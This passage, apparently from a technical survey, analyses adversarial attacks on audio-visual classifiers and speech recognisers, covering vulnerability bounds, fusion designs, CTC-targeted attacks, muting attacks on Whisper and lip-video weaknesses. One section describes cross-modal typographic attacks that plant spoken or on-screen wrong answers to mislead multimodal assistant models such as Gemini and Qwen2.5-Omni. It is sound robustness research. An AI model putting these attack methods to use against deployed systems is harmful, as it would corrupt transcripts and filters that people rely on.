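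For an attack on the images, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes $c_v\tau_v$. If the numerator is 6, $c_a\tau_a$ is 12 and $c_v\tau_v$ is 3, the attacker needs a sound perturbation of at least 0.5 or an image perturbation of at least 2. Yang, Wei and colleagues call $c\tau$ the vulnerability indicator. In their ordinary classifier on Kinetics-Sounds, this indicator was higher for sound than for images, which agrees with the attack results.

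The formula also suggests how a model can come to depend on a fragile stream. Ordinary training gives more weight to whichever stream best separates the classes on clean clips, regardless of how easily its features shift. Once that stream separates the classes well enough, training does little to improve the other, whose margin stays small. The other stream then provides less evidence to counter an attack on the first.

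Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, use a measure that is easier to compute. They perturb the features that represent each stream, not the raw sound or pixels, and set each budget as a fraction $\lambda$ of the size of those features. If $x_m$ stands for the features of stream $m$, a small step in the most harmful direction raises the loss by about

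$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\,\|x_m\|\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\| .$$

A stream's vulnerability is the product of its feature norm and its gradient norm. Suppose the sound features have a norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.2, while the image features have a norm of 4 and a gradient norm of 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the loss rises by 0.1 through the sound and 0.2 through the images. The images are more vulnerable, although the attack on them is smaller in absolute size.

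Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested a transformer on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset for judging sentiment from video, speech audio and text. They measured the vulnerability of each input and found that video was the most vulnerable. To check the measure, they shifted the attack budget towards the more vulnerable inputs without raising the total. This slightly reduced the share of clips that an undefended model classified correctly both before and after the attack, from 22.9% to 21.7%. Against one model trained to resist attacks, the same shift at a larger total budget reduced the share from 61.7% to 53.6%.

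This gives the measure limited support. The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, which is less likely to hold for steps as large as those tested, 20% and 50% of the features' size. An attacker would also need access to the features inside the system.

### Why equal budgets are not equal attacks

Li, Qu and colleagues gave sound and video the same $\ell_2$ budget, and Tian and Xu gave them the same $\ell_\infty$ budget in several experiments. Equal budgets don't necessarily make the comparison fair, because a budget of 0.1 means different things for a spectrogram and for a video.

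The units that measure the size of an attack are arbitrary. Suppose an engineer multiplies every spectrogram value by ten and divides the weights in the sound encoder's first layer by ten. The model gives the same answers, but a budget of 0.1 now allows only a tenth of the former change to the sound, so the sound stream looks more robust. The vulnerability indicator of Yang, Wei and colleagues has the same weakness, because $\tau_a$ also shrinks to a tenth. Rescaling doesn't affect the measure from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, because the features grow by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. That measure does change if the engineer adds a constant to every feature, which alters the size of the features but not their information.

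The number of values in each stream matters too. Tian and Xu's waveform has 66,150, against 150,528 in a standard colour frame. In the linear model described earlier, with $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, whereas an $\ell_2$ budget can shift it by only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. With equal $\epsilon$ and $m$, an attack on the frame can shift the output 2.3 times as far as one on the waveform under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and 1.5 times as far under the $\ell_2$ norm. For a video of 30 such frames, the ratios are about 68 and 8. These ratios won't carry over directly to trained networks, which aren't linear and have weights of varying size, but they show that the choice of norm can make one stream easier to attack.

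Changes of equal numerical size may also differ in how noticeable they are. For a waveform, this depends on how loud the passage is. In many systems, the entries in a spectrogram are natural logarithms of energy, so adding 0.1 to one raises the energy in that band by about 10.5%, whether the band was loud or faint. In an image, a change to a pixel is easier to see on a plain wall than on gravel.

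The size of the attack budget strongly affects how much damage an attack does. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked a sound-only AudioSet model that scored 0.392 on clean clips. Its score fell to 0.262 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 and to 0.104 with a budget of 0.3. They also attacked the sound input of a combined model that merges separate predictions, and its mAP fell from 0.44 to 0.27 with a budget of 0.3. They did not attack the video, so the results show that attacking sound can do serious harm but not that sound is easier to attack than video.

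Because the outcome is so sensitive to the budget, the small gap between 0.310 and 0.339 in the later AudioSet results could easily have reversed if the experimenters had allowed slightly more change to the video or slightly less to the sound. The 79-point gap on Kinetics-Sounds is much harder to attribute to the choice of budgets.

A poor search for the perturbation can also make a stream look robust. Li, Ma and colleagues restricted some of their attacks to part of the spectrogram. With a budget of 0.1, an attack on all 64 frequency bands reduced the model's score to 0.262, while an attack on the lowest 20 or so reduced it to 0.192. The best attack on all the bands must be at least as strong as the best attack on the low ones, because it could alter only those. The researchers optimised one fixed pattern on the training clips, so either the search stopped too early or the unrestricted pattern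 fitted those clips too closely. In both cases the model was less robust than 0.262 suggests. An equally weak search on only one stream would distort a comparison between sound and images.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

If the attacker wants to go unnoticed, it is natural to compare sound and image attacks that people notice equally often. Experimenters could play volunteers the original clip and the altered one, in random order, and ask which was altered. They could adjust the sound and image budgets separately until volunteers are right equally often for both, say 60% of the time (guessing gives 50%), before comparing the damage to the model. The volunteers should watch the whole clip with its soundtrack, since a faint hiss may be harder to notice while something is happening on screen.

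None of the comparisons described so far between attacks on sound and attacks on images includes a test of this kind. The closest test uses a cruder attack, which adds readable or audible words instead of a computed perturbation. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) chose a wrong answer for each question about a video, put it either in an added voice or in text on the screen, and counted how often the model gave that answer. On-screen text had the higher success rate in all 12 comparisons, across four models and three sets of questions. The margin varied a lot. On WorldSense, a general set of video questions, the rates for Gemini 3.7 Flash were 56.7% for text and 43.4% for speech, but for a smaller Gemini model they were 49.8% and 48.3%.

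This design holds the clip, the question and the attacker's goal constant and avoids comparing pixels with air pressure, but it doesn't control how noticeable the attacks are. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured noticeability only for the speech, with 16 people and 30 videos. At the volume used in their main experiments, listeners noticed the added voice in every rating, and the model (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) gave the attacker's answer 54.7% of the time. At a fortieth of that volume, listeners noticed no added voice in 77.3% of ratings, and the model gave the attacker's answer 21.9% of the time. With the voice muted, it still did so 18.3% of the time, because a model sometimes picks that answer by mistake. The barely audible voice therefore added less than four points. Without matching figures for faint or small text, the 12 wins for text may only mean that the text was more conspicuous.

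A fair comparison would also use the same clips for both attacks and report the results by class, because averages can hide large differences. In the sound-only model of Li, Ma and colleagues, an attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced average precision from 76.5% to 60.5% for speech, from 85.1% to 4.3% for civil defence sirens, and from 86.5% to 0.2% for change ringing, a style of church-bell ringing. Li, Qu and colleagues later reported, however, that sirens and bells were among the more robust sounds, and traffic and machinery among the less robust. The two studies used different models and attacks, so sounds that are easy to attack in one system may not be easy to attack in another.

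They did find a pattern behind the differences between classes. They blended the features of pairs of clips from the same class in random proportions and checked whether the model still assigned the blend to that class. Classes that passed this test more often tended to lose less under attack. Sound could therefore look like the safer stream in a dataset where many classes pass the test on sound and few pass it on images, even if the two encoders were equally good.

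For some attackers, a fair test would allow the same loss of viewing quality in each stream, rather than equally detectable changes. Li, Qu and colleagues have in mind content filters, which check videos as people upload them. Someone trying to get a banned video past a filter may not care if viewers hear a hiss or see some grain, as long as the video is still worth watching. The changes allowed could then be much larger than unnoticeable ones, and the test could rank the two streams differently.

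## Why can one corrupted stream override a clean one?

Most fusion steps add up the evidence from the two streams. An attack on one stream leaves the clean stream's contribution unchanged, but it can often shift the attacked stream's contribution by much more than the clean stream adds. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it includes no clips in which one stream is badly misleading and the model should rely on the other.

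### The clean margin and the largest shift

A model that chooses between "cello" and "guitar" might compute a score from each stream and add the two, answering "cello" if the total is positive and "guitar" if it is negative. Suppose the video scores +2 and the sound +1 on a clean cello clip, for a total of +3. If an attacker can lower the sound score by 5, to −4, the total becomes −2 and the model answers "guitar", even though the video score is still +2.

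Call the clean total the margin. Write $m_a$ and $m_v$ for the clean scores from sound and video, and $D_a$ for the largest drop that the attacker can cause through the sound within the budget. The answer is safe from every sound-only attack if

$$m_a+m_v>D_a .$$

A sound-only model is right only when $m_a>D_a$, so in the example it can withstand a drop of up to 1. Adding the clean video raises that limit to 3. An attack on the sound doesn't affect a video-only model. If the drop is between 1 and 3, the combined model is still right but the sound-only model is wrong. Above 3, the combined model is wrong too, and only the video-only model is right. This matches the ordering that Tian and Xu measured, with the combined model between the two single-stream models. It also explains why the clean stream helped less under MIM than under FGSM, since a stronger attack raises $D_a$ while $m_v$ stays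 the same.

The addition is realistic because a classifier that concatenates features and then applies a linear layer compares any two classes by this kind of sum. Yang, Wei and colleagues derived their bound for single-stream attacks from it. Their bound for joint attacks keeps the same numerator and replaces the denominator with $\sqrt{(c_a\tau_a)^2+(c_v\tau_v)^2}$. In the earlier example, with a numerator of 6 and vulnerability indicators of 12 for sound and 3 for images, the model could withstand any sound perturbation smaller than 0.5. Under a joint attack that figure is 6/√153, or about 0.485. Access to the images helps the attacker very little here, because nearly all the change comes through the sound. Both figures are guarantees, so a larger perturbation may or may not succeed.

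*SAGG* (2026) gives a version for any number of classes and streams. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which any class score can change as the attacked stream changes, perturbations smaller than the margin divided by $2L$ cannot change the answer. The 2 accounts for attacks that lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. With a margin of 3 and an $L$ of 5, the limit is 0.3. The clean streams affect this limit only through the margin.

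A stream's contribution to clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much an attacker can lower accuracy through it. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a model to judge whether clips from film reviews are positive or negative, using text, video and sound. It was right 79.8% of the time, and a version without sound was right 78.6% of the time, so sound added about one percentage point. A PGD attack on the sound alone cut accuracy to 56.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

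### Averaging probabilities instead of scores

A raw score can grow without limit, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. When a late-fusion model averages probabilities, an attack on one stream therefore can't move the average by more than that stream's weight. Suppose the video gives "cello" a probability of 0.9 and an attack forces the sound's probability for "cello" down to 0. With equal weights, the average is 0.45 and the model's answer changes. With a weight of 0.4 on the sound and 0.6 on the video, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the model still answers "cello".

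This protects the model only against attacks on the sound. If the attacker instead forces the images' probability to 0, the sound can supply at most 0.4 even when it is certain, and the model answers "guitar". Two weights that add up to 1 can't both be below one half, so no fixed weighting can protect the model against complete corruption of whichever stream the attacker chooses. Equal weights give a tie at best.

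The same trade-off appears in a bound from Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, for models that take a weighted sum of separate scores. Their theorem covers joint attacks. If only the sound changes, the same reasoning guarantees safety up to a perturbation of size

$$\frac{w_a\xi_a+w_v\xi_v}{w_a\tau_a},$$

where the $w$ are the weights, the $\xi$ are each stream's margin for the correct class, and $\tau_a$ is the fastest rate at which the sound margin can change. Take margins of 1 for sound and 2 for video, and a rate of 5 for both. Equal weights guarantee safety up to 0.6 for an attack on either stream. Cutting the sound's weight to 0.25 raises the figure for sound to 1.4 and lowers the one for images to about 0.47. A designer who knows which stream is exposed should clearly make that trade, but one who doesn't is only moving the weakness around.

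When late fusion averages raw scores, there is no cap on how much one stream can change the result. Yang, Lin and colleagues built a late-fusion model for EPIC-Kitchens that averaged the scores of separate models for frames, motion and sound. It chose the right verb for 56.8% of clean clips, but for at most 0.4% when they attacked any one stream and left the other two clean. If the model had averaged probabilities instead, and both clean models had given the right verb 0.9, an attacked stream giving it 0 would have left an average of 0.6, enough for the model to still choose that verb. They did not test this, and with 126 verbs to choose from, the clean models would often give the right one a lower probability than 0.9.

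A model could also set new weights for each clip, giving less weight to whichever stream looks unreliable. But the weights then depend on the inputs, so the attacker can target them too. One of the sound-only attacks that Hussain and colleagues designed searches for a sound that reduces the model's attention to the video.

### Two witnesses who disagree

Suppose the sound in a clip indicates a guitar and the frame indicates a cello. Someone could have altered the soundtrack of a cello clip or the picture in a guitar clip. Either change leads to the same pair of predictions, so the predictions alone aren't enough to determine which stream was altered. Their disagreement shows that one is wrong, but with only two predictions, there is no majority to show which. This makes an attacked stream harder to handle than a missing one, a difference that *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal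 Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) also notes in a study of medical data.

Confidence is a poor way to decide which input to trust when they disagree. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested it on a system that classifies Reddit data from text and a table of other features. When the text input failed, plain late fusion made errors on 45.0% of cases. Weighting each input by its confidence gave the same error rate, because the failed input remained confident. Using only the better input would have given 29.4%. The text failure was accidental, but an attacker can deliberately raise the confidence of a wrong prediction, as in the example where the sound's probability for "cello" fell to 0.

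A third stream can help show which of two conflicting streams is corrupted, provided the model compares the streams and doesn't merely add them up. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a small network to use the features from three streams to identify the one that did not fit with the others, or to report that all were clean. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a driving task with a camera image and two depth maps, the network identified the attacked stream at least 93.5% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens the rate was between 73.4% and 88.6%, depending on the stream. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. The driving inputs largely show the same objects, while a kitchen's sounds and movements often carry different information, which makes them less useful for checking one another.

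Even a majority of streams can mislead a model if an attacker corrupts two out of three. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaced one, two or all three of the inputs to a question with unrelated material. In about 98% of cases where all three were wrong, human annotators thought a model should decline to answer. They thought so in at most 4% of cases where one correct input remained. One correct stream is therefore usually enough to support the right answer, if the model can identify it.

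With only sound and images, identifying the corrupted stream takes evidence beyond the two predictions. Knowing what the attacker can access might help. For example, a security firm that controls its own cameras but receives sound over an open network has good reason to suspect the sound. Lightly compressing each stream or adding a little noise might also help. A perturbation fitted closely to one recording may stop working after such a change, in which case that stream's prediction would change while the clean stream's stayed the same. This evidence is weaker if an attacker expects the check, because they can try to build a perturbation that survives it.

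### What clean training leaves undecided

When a model trains on clean pairs, the loss depends on the total of the video and sound scores, not on how much each contributes. In the two-class example, a total of +3 gives "cello" a probability of about 0.95 and a loss of about 0.05, whether the video and sound contribute +2 and +1, 0 and +3, or +10 and −7. The loss is also computed only on the unaltered recording, so it doesn't measure how sharply the sound score would change if someone altered the recording slightly.

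*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) works this out for a linear model that predicts a number from two sources. Each source has some information of its own, and some information is in both. Suppose the shared information should have a total weight of 10. The model can give the first source's copy a weight of 1 and the second's a weight of 9, or use 5 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 10. An error of 1 in the second source's copy shifts the prediction by 9 in the model with weights 1 and 9, but only by 5 in the model with equal weights. Both models make no errors on clean data, so clean data can't show which one is safer.

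The safest way to split the weight on shared information between two sources depends on how heavily the model weights the information that only each source has. Kim and Ghosh assumed independent random noise on one source at a time and minimised the squared error in the worse of the two cases. Suppose the weights on the sources' own information are 1 and 3, and the weight on the shared information is 4. Dividing the 4 equally gives an expected squared error of 1² + 2² = 5 times the noise variance if the first source is noisy, and 3² + 2² = 13 times if the second is. Taking 3 from the first source and 1 from the second gives 10 times in both cases, which lowers the worst case from 13 to 10. A better split can't remove the damage, because the model still relies on each source for the information that only that source has.

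Real training data aren't perfectly clean. Kinetics-Sounds, for example, includes clips whose sound has little to do with the picture. A model trained on them could learn to give sound less weight overall, but it would do so for all soundtracks, not just corrupted ones. An attack is also worse than a mismatch, because a mismatched soundtrack is only unhelpful, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation that misleads this particular model the most.

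Tests with mismatched sound and video suggest that models learn rather crude habits for handling such conflicts. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested four models on questions about what they heard or saw when the two streams came from different events. Accuracy fell by roughly 15–25% on both kinds of question for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2, as if they were blending the two streams. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered questions about the picture about as well as before, but their accuracy on questions about the sound fell to 1–4%, so they were in effect following the video whenever the two streams disagreed.

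Training on conflicts can change such habits. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) used conflicts in which the right answer followed the sound. Training on a full set of matching and conflicting combinations raised the model's accuracy on these conflicts from 42.8% to 61.3%. With modality dropout, which hides one stream during training, accuracy was only 43.8%. Practice at working without a stream apparently does little to prepare a model for when that stream is present and wrong. The conflicts were whole mismatched inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would help against a computed perturbation.

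### A theorem about a single clip

Li, Qu and colleagues proved, in the theorem mentioned at the start, that for at least one clip, a perturbation of one stream can change the combined model's answer even if it is no larger than the smallest one that would flip that stream's own prediction. Because the theorem guarantees only that such a clip exists, it doesn't show that fusion is unsafe in general.

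The proof uses a two-class model that adds a sound score and a video score, and a clip on which the sound is right and the video is wrong. As before, positive scores favour the correct class. Suppose the sound contributes +3 and the video −1, for a correct total of +2. A perturbation that lowers the sound score smoothly from +3 to 0 must pass through +0.5. At that point a sound-only model would still be right, but the combined total is −0.5, so the combined model is wrong. The proof also covers clips where the video is wrong by more than the sound is right, which the combined model misclassifies without any attack.

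So the combined model can be easier to break than a model with only the attacked stream, but the proof relies on a clip where the unattacked stream is misleading. When both streams are right, as in the cello example, the second stream makes the attack harder, because the sound score has to drop by 3 instead of 1. The theorem therefore shows little more than that adding a stream doesn't always help.

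### Where the streams meet

If a model scores the sound and video separately and then adds the scores, an attack on the sound at least cannot change the video's score. If the model mixes the streams earlier, the later layers process both together, so a change in the sound can also affect how they process the picture. This suggests that early fusion is less robust, and it was in the one direct comparison on a large dataset.

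Li, Ma and colleagues trained four combined models with the same kinds of encoder on AudioSet. The early-fusion model joined the video features to the spectrogram. Two middle-fusion models joined them to the sound features at an earlier or a later layer, and the late-fusion model merged the predictions of two full networks. They attacked the models with a universal sound perturbation with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3.

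| Model | Clean mAP | mAP under sound attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.41 | 0.07 | 17% |
| Middle fusion, earlier layer | 0.41 | 0.19 | 46% |
| Middle fusion, later layer | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Late fusion | 0.44 | 0.27 | 61% |
| Sound only | 0.392 | 0.104 | 27% |

The later the model combines sound and video, the more of its score it keeps under attack. With early fusion it scores 0.07, below the attacked sound-only model's 0.104. Taken at face value, this means the early-fusion model would have scored higher without the clean video.

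That last comparison is unreliable because the attack on the sound-only model was weaker than it could have been. As at the smaller budget described earlier, attacks confined to part of the spectrogram did more damage. One on the lowest 20 or so frequency bands cut the sound-only score to 0.077, and one on the next 20 cut it to 0.084. Early fusion's score of 0.07 is barely lower than 0.077. The search for an attack on early fusion may also have been poor, in which case a better attack would lower its score further.

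The ranking of the fusion methods is more reliable, since the gap between 0.07 and 0.27 is large, but its cause is less certain. The late-fusion model had the most parameters and the early-fusion model the fewest, so size may explain part of the difference. There is also no score for video alone. Late fusion's 0.27 is well above the score of the attacked sound-only model, but it may still be lower than the clean video could have achieved by itself.

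### Adding, concatenating and gating

Tian and Xu compared methods that all join the streams at the same depth. They ran FGSM on the 104 test videos in MIT-MUSIC, with a budget of 0.06 for each attacked stream.

| Fusion | Clean (%) | Sound attacked (%) | Images attacked (%) | Both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
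| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

The choice of method matters a lot when the attack is on the sound. Concatenation gets 54 videos right and summation gets 37, although the two are equally accurate on clean clips. The choice hardly matters when the attack is on the images, where four of the five methods get between 45 and 47 videos right and FiLM gets 41. Under the joint attack, the two methods that concatenate get 16 and 14 right, and the other three get 4 or 5.

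Tian and Xu conclude from the joint attacks that more interaction between the streams might make a model less robust. Their results only loosely fit this conclusion, since gated concatenation involves more interaction than a plain sum but does better under both the sound attack and the joint one. The results differ more clearly between methods that keep the two sets of features side by side and methods that add them together. This may be because the final layer can give separate weights to concatenated features, but must apply one set of weights to both streams after a sum.

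Gating does give the attacker another route. Suppose two image features contribute +3 and −1 to the score for "cello", so the clean picture favours "cello" by 2. In a gated model, the sound multiplies each contribution by a number between 0 and 1. An attack on the sound that cuts the first multiplier to 0.2 and leaves the second at 1 turns the picture's contribution into 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The image now counts as evidence for "guitar", even though no pixel has changed. FiLM's multipliers come from an ordinary linear layer, so they can also be negative, which reverses a feature's effect. FiLM has the lowest score under the sound attack, as one would expect, but it was also about five points less accurate on clean clips, and its drop in accuracy under attack is about the same as the gated sum's.

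These comparisons use a small test set and a one-step attack. Gates make the loss curve more sharply, which can make a single large step less effective, so the five might well rank differently under PGD. Kim and Ghosh found some support for the difference between adding features and keeping them separate, in a car detector that uses a camera and a laser scanner. They added strong random noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the worse of the two results. Average precision on the easiest cars fell from 76.4% to 47.4% when the detector averaged the two sets of features, and from 77.8% to 62.0% when it placed the sets side by side and then learned which features to mix.

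## How are audio-visual speech recognisers attacked through sound or lip video?

An audio-visual speech recogniser transcribes what a person says from the voice and a video of the mouth. Attackers can use the same gradient methods as against event classifiers, but because the output is a sentence, an attack can corrupt a few words, delete the whole transcript or replace it with a different sentence. The main early study of such attacks perturbed the sound and the lip video together. Much of what researchers know about attacking either stream alone comes from ordinary speech recognisers and lip readers, which each use only one stream.

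### From sound and mouth images to words

Recognisers usually receive only the mouth region of each video frame. In a typical procedure, described in *Lipreading using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2020), software finds the face in each frame, aligns it with an average face, crops a 96 by 96 pixel square around the mouth and converts it to greyscale, since colour made no apparent difference to accuracy. The crops and the sound then go through encoders and a fusion step, as in the cello classifier, but a speech recogniser keeps a separate list of features for each moment because the order of the sounds matters.

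The simplest task is to recognise a single word, which is ordinary classification. Each clip in the Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW) dataset is 29 frames from a BBC broadcast, and the model picks which of 500 words is spoken at the centre. In the GRID dataset, speakers read six-word commands with a fixed pattern, such as "place blue at B two now", and the model must produce the whole sentence. *LipNet* (Assael, Shillingford and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to produce these sentences from mouth images alone.

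A GRID clip has 75 frames, and the command above has 23 characters, counting spaces. The training data don't show which frames belong to which character. Assael and colleagues handled this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that many speech recognisers also use.

### How CTC scores a sentence

At each time step, a CTC recogniser gives a probability to every character and to an extra symbol called the blank, which means that nothing new is starting. To get the text, the software merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then removes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, then "aat", "att", "at–", "a–t" and "–at" all turn into "at". Each of these is an alignment of the word with the three time steps. (A double letter, as in "green", needs a blank between its two copies, or they would merge.)

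The probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum:

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x,y)=-\ln\sum_{\pi\in A(y)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the text, $A(y)$ the set of its alignments, and $p_t(\pi_t\mid x)$ the probability of symbol $\pi_t$ at step $t$. Suppose the recogniser gives these probabilities:

| Time step | a | t | Blank |
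|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The alignment "a–t" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28. The other four add 0.112, 0.168, 0.042 and 0.048, so the total for "at" is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43.

If an attacker perturbs the end of the clip so that step 3 gives the blank 0.9 and "t" only 0.1, the probability of "at" drops to 0.265 and its loss rises to 1.33. The most likely text is now "a", at 0.495, so the damage at one step has removed one letter and left the other unchanged.

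This is partly a property of CTC. As *Can DNNs learn to lipread full sentences?* (2018) points out, CTC treats its predictions at different steps as independent of one another given the input. The alternative is a decoder that chooses each character or word based on those it has already output. *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (2016) presented one that could work from video, sound or both. Such a decoder learns which words tend to follow which, and this probably has two opposing effects on an attack. The decoder may correct a slightly damaged word, but a wrong word early in the sentence can also cause errors in the rest of it.

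### Spoiling a sentence or choosing a new one

Researchers usually measure the damage from an untargeted attack by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number spoken. If the recogniser turns "place blue at B two now" into "place blue by B two", it has substituted one word and deleted another, for an error rate of 2/6, or 33%.

A targeted attack lowers the loss on a text the attacker has chosen:

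$$\min_{\delta}\;L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta,\;y_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

In the small example, an attacker aiming for "a" would have seen the loss on that text fall from 2.21 to 0.70.

A targeted attack usually counts as a success only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) also applies this standard. It is hard to meet, since an attack that forced each of six words independently with a probability of 0.9 would get the whole sentence right only 53% of the time.

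Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC-trained recogniser that uses sound alone, and succeeded every time. They could make it transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose, hide a sentence in music, or make it treat speech as silence. The chosen phrase could run to 50 characters per second of audio, far faster than anyone talks. This is the most CTC allows, because DeepSpeech produces 50 time steps a second and can write at most one new character at each.

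### The early attacks on audio-visual recognisers

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) attacked two recognisers, one trained on LRW and the other on GRID. They did this to produce clips for testing a detector that looks for a mismatch between voice and lips.

The LRW recogniser identified 97.20% of words on clean clips. FGSM cut this to between 10% and 38%, depending on how large the perturbations were allowed to be, and an iterative version cut it to about zero.

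On GRID, Carlini and Wagner's targeted method made the recogniser produce the attacker's exact sentence in 2% of cases at the least favourable budgets and 77% at the most favourable. An attack can change many words and still rarely produce the whole target sentence. If the six words were independent, an exact-match rate of 2% would correspond to forcing each word about 52% of the time, and 77% to about 96%.

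In both experiments they perturbed the sound and the lip video together, so the results don't show whether clean lip video would have kept a transcript accurate when the sound was corrupted, or the reverse. The results do suggest a limit on single-stream attacks, because an attacker who may alter both streams can leave one alone. The best joint attack therefore does at least as much harm as the best attack on one stream with the same budget. If the search by Ma and colleagues came close to the best possible, single-stream attacks at their budgets would have succeeded no more often than theirs did, and perhaps much less often.

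### Sound-only recognisers in 2026

Attacks on audio-only speech recognisers are much more advanced than attacks on audio-visual ones, which take the same kind of sound input. Two papers from June 2026 show how advanced the audio-only attacks have become.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied attacks on live speech, where the attacker can't compute a perturbation for the whole sentence because the speaker hasn't finished it. Their system records one to four seconds of speech, transcribes it and uses a language model (Llama 3 8B) to predict the next words. A small network then uses the sound and the text to produce a three-second perturbation to add to the speech that follows. This takes about 0.6 seconds.

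The attack targeted Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer fine-tuned with CTC, and raised its error rate on read English from 2.05% to 35.63%. This was roughly three times the damage done by the best earlier live attack. The perturbation had a hundredth of the speech's energy, or about a tenth of its typical amplitude. Using the text as well as the sound raised the error rate by up to 20 percentage points compared with using sound alone.

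With no delay between listening and attacking, this method did better than PGD, even though PGD had the complete recording. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the predicted words are valuable. But an attacker with the full recording could use any perturbation that their network finds, so the best such attack must be at least as strong at the same budget and over the same three seconds. Their PGD either stopped too early or raised the CTC loss in ways that didn't produce many wrong words.

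*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser. The table gives word error rates on English read aloud. The last column is for a version of the model trained on attacked recordings.

| Attack | Ordinary Whisper-small (%) | Trained on attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 |
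| MIM | 77.65 | 16.20 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 71.26 |

Muting Whisper places one universal sound in front of the speech, which makes the recogniser transcribe almost nothing. This attack has no counterpart in an event classifier, which must always choose a class. It almost completely stopped working once the recogniser had been trained on attacks.

Liao and colleagues designed the feature attack, which alters a recording's speech features rather than adding anything to the waveform. They extract the features with a separate speech model, change them by up to 10% of their overall size, and use a speech synthesiser to turn the result back into a voice. The search adjusts the features to make the correct transcript less likely, with a penalty for jerky changes and high-pitched artefacts. The altered recordings also raised the error rates of recognisers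 not used in the search, to 53.0% for Whisper-large and 42.1% for a CTC model based on Wav2Vec 2.0.

The table doesn't compare attacks of equal size. A limit on features can't be converted into a limit on the waveform, so the feature attack may be changing the recording much more than PGD does. Hussain and colleagues also tested Whisper and found that errors depended mainly on the size of the perturbation and much less on the objective used to produce it. Muting Whisper suggests that this isn't a general rule, since an objective suited to the recogniser's weaknesses left nearly every transcript empty.

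### Attacks on lip video

Far less work exists on attacks through lip video. *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* (2021) cites two attacks on lip readers: *FATALRead*, which according to its full title aims to fool visual speech recognition models, and an attack on LipNet's sentence-level lip reading. Both perturb the video, which is the only input these models have. Their success rates therefore apply to a video-only baseline and don't show whether clean audio would have kept the transcript correct.

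The mouth region seems a small target because a 96-by-96 grey crop has 9,216 values, about a sixteenth as many as a standard colour frame. The software also discards changes elsewhere in the picture when it cuts out the mouth. An attacker who edits the original video has to allow for alignment, resizing and conversion to grey, any of which can blur or shift a finely tuned pattern. An attacker who can edit the crops inside the system avoids these problems.

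But the region still gives an attacker many values to change, even though it is small compared with full video. An LRW clip has 29 crops with 267,264 values in total, while its soundtrack, at 16,000 samples a second, has about 18,600. If many tiny changes add up as they do in a linear model, an attacker could have a large effect by changing each value in the lip video only slightly. The alignment may also help the attacker, because it puts the mouth in nearly the same place in every crop, and a fixed pattern would then line up across frames and speakers.

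Lip-reading models also depend on very fine detail. *Multi-dimensional Spatio-temporal Feature Enhancement for Lip Reading* estimates that the lip positions for easily confused sounds such as "p" and "b" can differ by as little as 0.3 to 0.7 millimetres. If a crop covers about 10 centimetres of the face, each pixel spans about a millimetre, so the difference is less than one pixel. An attacker should easily be able to make a model that relies on such slight cues mistake one word for another that looks similar.

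Timing is another weak point. *Lipreading using Temporal Convolutional Networks* reports that removing one random frame from an LRW clip noticeably lowers accuracy, because models memorise that clips have 29 frames with the word in the middle. Training on clips with missing frames makes models less sensitive to this. The test removed frames at random rather than computing a perturbation, but a model that loses accuracy this way is unlikely to withstand a carefully chosen cut.

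### Words that look the same

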